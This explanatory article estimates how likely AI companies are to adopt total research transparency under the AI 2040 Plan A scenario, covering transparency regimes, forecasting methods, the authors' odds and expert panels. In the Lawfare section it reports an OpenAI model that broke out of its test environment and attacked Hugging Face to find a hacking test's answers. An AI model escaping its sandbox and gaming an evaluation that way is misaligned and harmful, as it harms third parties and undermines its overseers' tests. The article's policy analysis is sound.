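# Will AI companies adopt radical transparency? Expert probability estimates and how to use them

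## Radical transparency and what a probability of it means

In debates about AI governance, radical transparency means disclosure by AI companies that goes far beyond the safety reports they publish today. The debate concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to finished models and publish test results, but they treat most of their code, training methods and experiments as trade secrets. Some AI governance researchers want that work made public while it is still in progress.

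The most detailed version of the idea is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the launch on 9 July. Plan A is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially everything) arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. A central part of it is total research transparency, which would let the public see nearly all frontier AI research, including code, methods, experiments and training runs, while keeping finished models and customers' data protected. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Whether anyone should carry out the plan is a separate question from how likely they are to do so, and that likelihood depends on what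 exactly would count as carrying it out.

### Four regimes for frontier research

The AI Futures Project compares total research transparency with three alternatives. The four options differ mainly in what may leave the data centres where companies do their research. The "weights" in the table below are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Regime | Who sees the research | What may leave the research data centres | New training runs | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks (rough guess) |
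|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Nearly all research; weights go only to the data centres that serve customers | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the inside | Approved, partly redacted reports; weights for serving customers; the researchers themselves | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave | Weights for serving customers | Yes | 14% |
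| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | Nothing | No | Not applicable |

The percentages are the group's own guesses, and its members say they are not security experts. Total research transparency is below 100%, presumably because some progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay hidden.

Under total research transparency, companies would still own and run their data centres but would split them into two kinds. Inference data centres take in customers' requests and release only the outputs of approved models. Research data centres hold everything needed to produce a new model, and they record their activity in two internal databases. The opaque database holds the weights, the models' internal activations, some datasets and some training settings, and no human can read it, including the company's own staff. The transparent database holds the rest, such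 as code, prompts and the written reasoning that AI systems produce as they work. Only people physically inside the security boundary can browse it directly, but anyone outside can request an item, and a copy of anything released goes into a public database that is free to read.

A cap of about one megabyte per second on this outgoing traffic is meant to keep anyone from smuggling out the weights, and an auction decides whose requests go first. At that speed a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to send, so the cap would slow a theft but not rule it out, and the other protections would have to prevent it.

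Members of the public could also run experiments by buying computing time inside the research data centres. They would work there on the same terms as the companies' researchers, testing half-trained models, watching a training run's progress, or asking an AI system to carry out an analysis. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, proposes that, to a first approximation, everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. This does not require publishing the weights, Cotra notes, because the researchers cannot see them either.

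Customers would keep their privacy, with exceptions that a short definition tends to leave out. AI systems used in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to log what they do. Guards would carry those logs, along with some from ordinary use, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study. Only users of models behind the frontier could have a full guarantee that nobody retains their data.

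In an example the scenario sets in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, meaning AI that learns on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic discussion begins. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes this example and objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes between governments. However strong that objection is as a criticism of Plan A, it helps clarify the definition. Total research transparency determines who can see the research, but a further rule is needed to decide who can stop it.

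Filtered transparency keeps the auditors but removes the public's direct view of the research. Researchers work inside a security boundary alongside American and Chinese auditors, who see enough to check that both sides are keeping the agreement. The public gets reports that both sides have approved. The regime comes close to total research transparency if these reports are lightly redacted, and to algorithmic security if the redaction is heavy. No natural line divides the three regimes, so anyone forecasting the adoption of one has to choose where to draw it. Under filtered transparency, algorithms leak mainly through researchers, who can remember them when they go home.

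Algorithmic security closes that leak by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication, so outsiders have to trust the auditors almost completely. Shutdown is a ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computing power, which leaves no research to disclose. Governments would enforce it by requiring owners to declare their computing hardware and by inspecting sites. The AI Futures Project treats shutdown as part of a different plan, although its scenario includes about six months of it in 2029.

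### Disclosures that share the name

Companies already use the language of transparency for much smaller steps. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside frontier laboratories, then described how far AI agents had changed its researchers' daily work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three quantities: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) went a little further by publishing the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. OpenAI had released its own curve the month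 before. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarks that laboratories rarely share such data. But a loss curve shows outsiders how fast the models are improving without showing how the company achieved it.

Outside evaluation comes nearer to filtered transparency. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they rested on redacted material. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In the AI Futures Project's version of filtered transparency, the two sides to an international agreement approve what is released, whereas here the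 company being evaluated did.

Cotra, who works at METR, has also argued for "evidence transparency", a standard whose name is easily confused with total research transparency. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) uses the term to mean that outside investigators publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge for themselves. The standard allows redactions to protect trade secrets and gives the public no access to a company's research systems, so total research transparency would not have happened even if every frontier developer accepted it.

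### Three routes to adoption

"AI companies adopt total research transparency" can describe three events. A company might open its research by choice, a country might require all its frontier developers to do so by law, or governments might agree internationally that each will require it at home.

Competition discourages voluntary adoption. A frontier developer's lead rests largely on algorithms its rivals lack, and a company that published its algorithms when its rivals did not would give up that lead and get nothing in return. Cotra writes that the proposal would require "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up enormously valuable intellectual property. On that view, a leading company is very unlikely to do it voluntarily, even if companies often release a chart or a set of measurements.

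A national law would bind all domestic rivals, which removes part of that problem, but it would not bind rivals abroad. If American companies had to publish their research, Chinese companies could read it, and Cotra counts the loss of much of the American lead among the proposal's downsides. An international deal, the route Plan A takes, would address this by making disclosure mutual. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work on Plan A, has since moved some way towards domestic action. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The argument is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. This view is about regulating AI generally and does not commit Kokotajlo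 to a national law requiring total research transparency.

The legal and international routes also overlap. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did, so a successful deal would probably produce an American law as well. A forecaster who gives 4% to a national law and 6% to an international deal cannot add them to get 10%, because both could happen. The sum is correct only if the 4% is for a law without a deal.

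The same three levels appear in proposals for much weaker measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps for slowing AI development: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to the first step without waiting for others. By November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for an American law, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. There has been progress at both the voluntary and international levels, but none of it opens frontier research to the public.

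Some commitments fit none of the three routes cleanly. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies signed at the president's table, so their choice was not entirely free, but the accord is not law either. If a later accord of this kind promised open research, a forecaster who had predicted voluntary adoption might count it as a success, while one who had predicted legal compulsion might count it as a failure. They would need to have agreed beforehand on how to count such a case.

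### The event, the companies and the deadline

An estimate of a 10% chance that AI companies will adopt radical transparency cannot be right or wrong until the event is defined. "Radical transparency" could mean releasing redacted audit reports or opening every training run. Changing the companies covered or the deadline can affect the probability as much as switching between these definitions.

If five frontier developers each have a 5% chance of opening their research, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. In practice the decisions would not be independent. If the only realistic cause is a law that binds all five, they open together or not at all, and both chances are 5%. How much it matters whether a forecast is about "a company" or "the companies" therefore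 depends on how adoption would happen.

It is hard to decide which companies count as frontier developers. One obvious test is whether a company has used more than a set amount of computation in a training run, say 10²⁶ operations. In a forum note posted to *backslashN's Shortform* on 5 December 2026, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's statement that its frontier models had mostly used no more than that. A reply noted that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even if they did, the threshold could miss many models at or near the frontier, and a forecast tied to it could come true or fail for reasons that have little to do with openness.

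The probability of adoption also depends on the deadline. Suppose every year from 2027 on carries a 2% chance of adoption, if it has not happened already. The chance is then about 8% by the end of 2030 and about 25% by the end of 2040, so two people with the same view could give different figures because they have different deadlines in mind.

One usable definition of the event is that, by 31 December 2035, a US federal law is in force that requires every company on a named list to give the public access to its frontier training code, methods and experiments, with exceptions only for weights, customer data and narrowly defined security information. Forecasters call the written rules that decide such a question its resolution criteria. The best-known published estimate is for a much less precisely defined event. *AI 2040* puts 5–20% on "Plan A (or something like it)", a package that includes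 total research transparency.

### Subjective probability, calibration and the Brier score

A probability of total research transparency is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects the event. It cannot be estimated from repeated trials, as the chance of a roulette number can, because the next fifteen years of AI policy will happen only once. A choice between two tickets can make this number concrete. The first pays $100 if the event happens by the deadline. The second pays $100 if a ball drawn blindly from a bag of 100, five of them red, is red. Someone who does not mind which ticket they get has a subjective probability of 5%, or 0.05.

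Probability estimates are more precise than verbal ones. Cotra calls total research transparency "a very tall order" and thinks a more limited regime built on outside auditing is the most likely result. A reader could take this to mean that total transparency has a one in five chance or a one in five hundred chance, and those odds would justify quite different plans.

A sincere subjective probability can still be poor. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events and about 20 occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. If 60 occur, the estimates were much too low. Calibration can't be used to judge a single forecast, though, and a forecaster can achieve it with very little insight. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated,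 but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures more. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A confident correct forecast scores close to 0 and a confident wrong one close to 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Forecasters usually report an average over many questions.

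The formula also gives people a reason to state what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The first is smallest when p equals q, so stating a higher or lower probability than one believes, to look bold or to encourage a cause, makes the expected score worse.

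### Five per cent against fifteen

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of the same well-defined event, the adoption of total research transparency by a fixed date. One says 5% and the other says 15%. If the event hasn't happened by that date, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the second's is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The second score is nine times the first, but the outcome is only weak evidence that the first estimate was better. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. The first gave 95% to "it does not happen" and the second gave 85%, so the outcome favours the first by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12 to 1. An observer who began with no preference between the two estimates should now think it about 53% likely that the first was better, up from 50%.

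If the event had happened, the scores would have been 0.9025 and 0.7225, and the evidence would have favoured the second forecaster by 0.15/0.05, or 3 to 1. That is stronger evidence, but both forecasters thought the event was unlikely. It still would not prove that 15% was correct, because a forecast of 60% would have scored better than either.

The difference would show with enough questions. If events of this kind really happen 5% of the time, it takes about sixty independent questions, on average, before the evidence favours the 5% forecaster by 20 to 1. Weather forecasters collect sixty outcomes in two months, but the question of total research transparency has only one outcome, which may not be known until the 2030s.

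## The AI 2040 authors' odds

The best-known odds on Plan A began as quick guesses by five of the scenario's six authors (Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Ryan Greenblatt). Each put a probability on the main paths the United States might take as AI companies approach superintelligence. Lifland published the results in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to the scenario. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, reports the ranges as they stood in October.

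| Path | What happens | Odds, lowest to highest author |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A verified international slowdown, with total research transparency | 3–15% |
| Plan B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 8–15% |
| Plan C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months, without sabotage | 8–25% |
| Plan C | The leading company slows down by at least a month, with no domestic regulation | 10–20% |
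| Plan D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 25–50% |
| Other | Anything else, including Plan S, a halt to frontier progress for at least a few years | No range reported |

These are the odds that the world takes each path, but readers can easily mistake them for the odds that the path ends well. Hamamoto made this mistake in July, giving 42% as the team's chance of success, and corrected it in October. That figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if governments attempt Plan A.

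### Five people's answers

Each of the five authors gave a single number. The most sceptical said 3% and the most hopeful said 15%, so the 3–15% range is the spread of their estimates, not one forecaster's margin of error.

For Plan D, Hamamoto also lists the individual answers: 50% from Larsen, 30% each from Kokotajlo and Dean, 28% from Greenblatt and 25% from Lifland. Four of the five are within five points of each other, and only Larsen's is much higher. The Plan A answers could be similarly clustered near either end of their range. Asking more people can only widen a range or leave it unchanged, so its width is a poor measure of how much the group knows.

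All five authors think a near-full-speed race (Plan D) is more likely than the plan they recommend (Plan A). Their highest estimate for Plan A is 15%, and their lowest for Plan D is 25%.

The ranges pass a rough test of coherence. Each author's figures, including "other", must add up to 100%, which would be impossible if the low ends of the five ranges summed to more than 100%. The low ends sum to 54% and the high ends to 125%. But ranges this wide would pass even if some of the authors had never checked that their figures added up to 100%.

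The test does limit how much probability each author can have given to "other". Larsen put 50% on Plan D and at least 29% on the remaining four plans, which leaves at most 21%. Lifland put 25% on Plan D, which leaves at most 46% with the same minimum for the other four. The size of "other" matters for transparency because it includes shutdowns, which leave nothing to disclose, and presumably verified slowdowns that rely on auditors instead of the public, since those aren't quite Plan A.

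The odds also lack a date. The plans describe how the world gets through the period when AI takes over AI research, and the authors disagree about when that will be. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that it would probably happen by 2030, with a 50% chance by around 2028, and that Larsen's median was 2030. Kokotajlo's odds on Plan A are therefore mostly about a choice that governments would make within a few years, and they don't give the probability that a law will be in force by 2035. It is also unclear whether an agreement that collapsed after a year would count as Plan A, because the plan's reported definition has no minimum duration, unlike those of Plans C, C+ and S.

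### Where 5–20% comes from

The wider range comes from Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on 27 and 28 July. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked how likely American AI companies were to fail to block something like radical transparency. Answering from memory, Kokotajlo said that one of the supplements contained "quick numbers that we each threw out", and that the authors' estimates of whether governments would do Plan A, or something like it, ranged between "something like 5% and 20%". The podcast's written summary presents this range as the authors' probability, without the hedges.

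Kokotajlo was recalling the same supplement, so the gap between 3–15% and 5–20% is probably due to rounding. The looser event may also explain some of it, because counting near misses to Plan A can only raise the probability. Kokotajlo's own estimate may also have been rising at the time. In any case, both ranges come from one set of guesses, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

The evidence that Kokotajlo had changed his mind comes from the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August. The host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had moved Plan A from 15% to 18% and Plan D from 30% to 20%. Frazier linked the change to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers. Kokotajlo didn't dispute, confirm or explain the figures, and went on to answer Frazier's question about feedback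 from critics.

The starting figures fit the other evidence. The 30% for Plan D matches Hamamoto's figure for Kokotajlo, and 15% is the top of the reported range for Plan A, so Kokotajlo was the most hopeful of the five or tied for most hopeful. Hamamoto's October figures still use the old numbers, so the supplement had apparently not been updated. With the revision, the range for Plan A would be 3–18%.

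The revision is small. Moving from 15% to 18% changes the odds from about 0.18 to 0.22, which is the right response to evidence that is 1.24 times as likely if Plan A is coming as if it isn't. After the incident, Kokotajlo lowered his probability of a full-speed race (Plan D) by ten points but raised that of his own plan (Plan A) by only three, so the other seven went to sabotage, milder slowdowns or something else.

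In the same weeks, Kokotajlo also mentioned that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. He told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. That is a reason to lower the odds of Plan D, but the letter was about speed, and a company can accept a slower pace while keeping its algorithms secret.

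### From the plan to transparency alone

None of these odds is for total research transparency by itself. Rodriguez came close to asking for that figure, but Kokotajlo gave the odds for the whole plan. Neither the Lawfare interview nor Hamamoto's account of the supplement contains a separate number. The odds for the plans still set some limits on the odds of transparency.

Plan A, as the supplement defines it, includes total research transparency, which Cotra calls the "beating heart" of the setup. Transparency therefore happens in every future where Plan A happens, and

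P(transparency) = P(Plan A) + P(transparency without Plan A).

The last term can't be negative, so nobody can coherently give transparency a lower probability than Plan A. To be coherent, the most sceptical author must therefore give transparency at least 3%, and Kokotajlo at least 15%, or 18% after the revision.

The true figure is probably not far above the floor. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that voluntary adoption was unrealistic, so the main remaining route is a national law without an international deal, which would fall under Plan C+. The authors put 8–25% on C+. If one in ten of those futures included such a law, that would add 0.8–2.5 percentage points to the floor, much less than the gap between the authors' estimates.

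All of this depends on taking Plan A strictly. Once the event becomes "Plan A or something like it", it includes deals without total research transparency, and its probability is no longer a floor. What remains is

P(transparency) ≥ P(Plan A or similar) × P(transparency, given Plan A or similar).

If half of those futures had full transparency, 5–20% for the loose version would guarantee only 2.5–10% for transparency.

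The second factor is probably well below one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some co-authors regarded total research transparency as nice to have and thought that more normal auditing would probably do. Kokotajlo disagreed, but said he would still be "very happy" with a system of independent auditors who could check the companies' answers. A government looking for a compromise could choose such a system, which would provide much of the verification without forcing companies to publish their most valuable secrets.

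The team's tabletop exercises give another reason. Participants play governments, companies and AI systems, and act as they think their side realistically would. About ten of the exercises began with the premise that the United States and China had informally agreed to do something like Plan A. Even so, players in at least one of them dropped total research transparency and simply restricted the computing power used for AI development. Kokotajlo described that to 80,000 Hours as "a more brute-force version of Plan A".

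That phrase casts some doubt on the 3–15% as well. The supplement defines Plan A strictly, but Kokotajlo summarised its numbers as odds on Plan A "or something like it". If the authors had the looser event in mind when guessing, the minimum probability of transparency implied by their numbers is lower than it looks. Applying the same factor of one half, the most sceptical author's 3% would imply a minimum of only 1.5%.

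Rodriguez also asked which aspect of Plan A was least likely to happen. Kokotajlo named three that seemed unlikely: a major deal with China, any rule that made companies go significantly slower than full speed, and total research transparency. He wasn't sure how to rank them, but thought transparency was probably the least likely. If so, his probability for it can't exceed his probability for either of the others.

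Kokotajlo gave no number for a deal with China, but his odds on the plans limit how likely one could be. Of the listed plans, only Plan A depends on a major deal, and any other deal would fall under "other". In the original figures, Plan D had 30% and Plans B, C+ and C had at least 26% in total. That leaves at most 44% for Plan A and "other" together, so by his ranking transparency could have at most 44% too. That limit is too high to be of much practical use, but the ranking does explain why transparency should stay close to the floor, because it means that in many futures where the two countries reach a deal, the companies still keep their research private.

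The authors' odds imply a 1.5% to 20% chance of total research transparency. The low figure is based on the most sceptical author's odds of Plan A, assuming that half of what that author counted as Plan A lacks full transparency. The high figure is Kokotajlo's revised 18%, read strictly, plus two percentage points for a national law. Most of the range comes from the authors' disagreement about Plan A itself, so a better derivation wouldn't narrow it much.

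### What "unlikely" tells a listener

Kokotajlo gave his ranking in words. He called all three parts of the plan unlikely, and elsewhere in the interview described Plan A as "within the realm of possibility". The announcement of *AI 2040* calls it "plausible enough to aim for". Like Cotra's "very tall order", these phrases are as consistent with a probability of 3% as with 20%.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, learned in 1951 that people take such phrases to mean very different odds. His office had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged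 from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

Defining probability words doesn't stop readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale in which "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probability the writers meant. Their answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the scale allowed, even among volunteers who could consult it. Answers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the number beside the word. Budescu and colleagues found similar results in a later study of 24 countries.

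On the IPCC's scale, 15% is "unlikely", while 3% is "very unlikely" and also "extremely unlikely", the term for anything below 5%. The five authors could all agree that Plan A is unlikely and still differ by a factor of five. A listener who makes the same error as people in the climate study may hear that total research transparency is unlikely and think of 25% or 30%, well above anything the authors' figures support.

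### How the authors arrived at their numbers

The authors made little effort to turn their judgements into careful probabilities. Kokotajlo called the numbers "just our guesses". Hamamoto reports that Lifland describes the supplement's estimates as rough best guesses whose specifics "aren't load-bearing" for the recommendation of Plan A. The estimates have no deadline and no rule for borderline cases, so nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for them, and the authors don't face the usual penalty for a careless answer. The authors had also discussed the same arguments while working on the scenario together for about a year, so their five guesses contain less information than five made separately.

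Small errors in judging each step of Plan A would be enough to move a guess from one end of the authors' range to the other. Suppose the plan needs four things: the American government decides it wants a verified slowdown, the Chinese government agrees, the two find a way of checking each other that both accept, and the deal includes total research transparency. If each step has the same probability, given that the earlier ones have happened, an overall 15% requires about 62% per step and an overall 3% requires about 42%. The most hopeful and the most sceptical author could therefore hold fairly similar views about each step.

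Kokotajlo's comments to 80,000 Hours suggest that several of these steps are hard. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects that they probably won't want a deal while both remain true. He thinks the United States is, if anything, less likely to want one, because it is ahead. Even if both governments wanted an agreement, chip smuggling could spoil it, because China can't prove it has declared all its chips if it doesn't know where they are.

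The results of the tabletop exercises are closer to a frequency. The team has run about a hundred, most of which started a few months before AI automates AI research, with no agreement in place. According to Kokotajlo, about four ended with an international agreement, already carried out, to shut down AI development and rebuild it slowly and transparently, much as in Plan A. That is roughly 4%, near the bottom of the authors' range. The count covers only games that also ended with a rogue AI at large and a secret national project still running, so the share with any agreement was higher. Kokotajlo says leaders in the games quite often turned to a shutdown, usually too late.

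That 4% deserves little weight because the players' moves reflect what they believe governments would do, so the games partly measure the opinions of people who accept an invitation to play. The games are useful because someone has to act out each step. When people do that, cooperation tends to come after the kind of disaster the plan is supposed to prevent.

### When forecasters want the outcome

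All five authors are estimating the chances of their own proposal. Psychologists use the term desirability bias for the tendency to think an outcome is more likely because you want it. In surveys of American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, Granberg and Brent (1983, *When Prophecy Bends*) found that people who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. Desire may not explain all of this, since supporters of a candidate also tend to know other supporters and hear more good news about the campaign.

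Experiments can separate the effects of wishes and information by giving people the same evidence and paying them for different outcomes. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues ran five experiments of this general kind in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010). They found a consistent bias when people had to predict which outcome would occur, but not when they judged how likely it was. The researchers suggest that people often assess the odds realistically, then favour the outcome they want when forced to guess.

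That is mildly reassuring about the 3–15%, because the authors gave likelihoods. All five also gave the highest probability to Plan D, the listed path they like least, which simple wishful thinking would not produce. But someone in a laboratory who could win a few dollars has much less at stake than someone who has spent a year on a plan to prevent a catastrophe. People who thought Plan A had no chance were also unlikely to spend a year writing it, so even honest authors will tend to be more hopeful than equally well-informed outsiders.

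Kokotajlo's way of forecasting politics could also bias his estimate. Asked which AI issues would matter most to voters, he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't trust anyone's predictions, so he works out what would be in people's interest and depicts them talking about that. He also believes that Plan A is in almost everyone's interest. Someone who believes that and forecasts this way will tend to overestimate support for the plan. He allows that people may be confused about their interests, and his estimate of 15–18% is low enough to account for a lot of such confusion.

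Advocacy can also bias estimates the other way. An author who wants to look sober has a reason to give a low number, and one who wants to alarm readers has a reason to exaggerate the chance of a full-speed race. There is no way to calculate the net effect of these motives. It seems fair to lower the Plan A estimates modestly to allow for the authors' hopes, but the research doesn't show by how much, and a large reduction would be hard to justify when the most sceptical author is already at 3%.

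### A record built on AI capabilities

Admirers of the scenario often point to its authors' past forecasts. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says that their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has been remarkably accurate so far, as has *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander, who collaborated on the scenario by rewriting parts of it, calls the team "the best AI forecasters alive" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

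The team's record is good, but most of it concerns how fast AI improves. Hamamoto notes that in August 2026 the team estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. That is a strong result for a scenario that many readers found outlandish in April 2025, though the team was assessing its own forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of AI research has also changed several times. He told Lawfare that it was 2027 when the team started writing *AI 2027*, 2028 when they published it, as late as 2030 towards the end of 2025, and then probably 2028 again.

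Forecasts of this kind rely on trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete or the growth of AI companies' revenue. A forecaster who notices a trend early and trusts it can do very well. There is no such trend for the adoption of total research transparency, which depends on a few decisions by governments that have never faced the question. Skill at forecasting AI capabilities may therefore not help in predicting it.

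The authors' record on politics is thinner and includes some misses. *AI 2027* depicted an American government that the leading AI company had largely captured. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration had been more willing to confront the companies than he had expected. He pointed out how quickly it had gone from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. The forecast predicted too little government action, which is some reason not to put the odds of Plan A near zero. But an administration can stop a company from releasing a model without making it publish anything, and it doesn't need China's consent to confront a company at home.

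Lifland is a partial exception because his forecasting record extends beyond AI. The *AI 2027* website listed him as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public platform with many questions about geopolitics and technology policy. His estimate for Plan A would be useful, but the reported range doesn't identify which author gave which figure.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim to be especially good at predicting what will be politically feasible. He told 80,000 Hours that the team asked many people and that he doesn't think anybody really knows. He thinks people in Washington understand what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years, once AI has changed things. If he is right, we have reason to doubt confident estimates in either direction, including critics' estimates of zero.

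## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI 2040 gave quick numbers for an event with no deadline. Researchers who run a structured elicitation instead settle the wording first, question many people separately, collect their reasons and, where they can, score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, has done this for AI in two large projects. Neither set out to estimate the chance of total research transparency, but both give some idea of what careful questioning adds to a quick estimate and how much error remains.

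### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, so comparing them with the experts helps separate knowledge of AI from skill at forecasting. In the first three surveys the two groups mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

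The surveys are roughly monthly, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. Many questions name a quantity and a date, and include a recent figure as a starting point. Respondents then give a central estimate, a low one (the 25th percentile) and a high one (the 75th). The median expert's central estimate was that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. The low estimate was 9%, which means a three-in-four chance that the share will be at least 9%.

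A single best guess would leave out each expert's own uncertainty. Across the questions that allowed the comparison, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's answers and 51% from disagreement between experts. For a yes-or-no event such as a new law, a probability already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, but the institute can instead ask for percentiles of the date when the event will happen.

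Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the experts' explanations averaged 92 words. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on analysts who explain what drives an outcome. If the question were total research transparency, readers could also learn from an explanation whether a forecaster who says 10% is thinking of a treaty, a national law or a voluntary pledge.

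The panel is due to run for three years, so the institute can ask the same people the same questions again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it did so, in the eighth survey, which repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. By contrast, Kokotajlo's move from 15% to 18% on Plan A is public only because an interviewer mentioned it.

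A forecast of what share of experts will choose an outcome is easy to mistake for the probability of that outcome. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each as the best match for reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that 23% of panelists will pick "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected both the announcement and the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. Anyone who asks what share of experts will call AI companies radically transparent in 2035 could make the same mistake with the answer.

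### A forecast of government restrictions

In LEAP's ninth survey, open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gives 50% by 2030. The spread from 2028 to 2034 shows how unsure a typical expert is about the date, not how much the experts disagree with one another, which could be much more.

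Those who expected an early restriction pointed to powers the EU would gain in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that companies' own restraint makes state action less necessary and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

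Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had expected the government to act against a frontier model within weeks would therefore have been marked wrong, even though the government did act.

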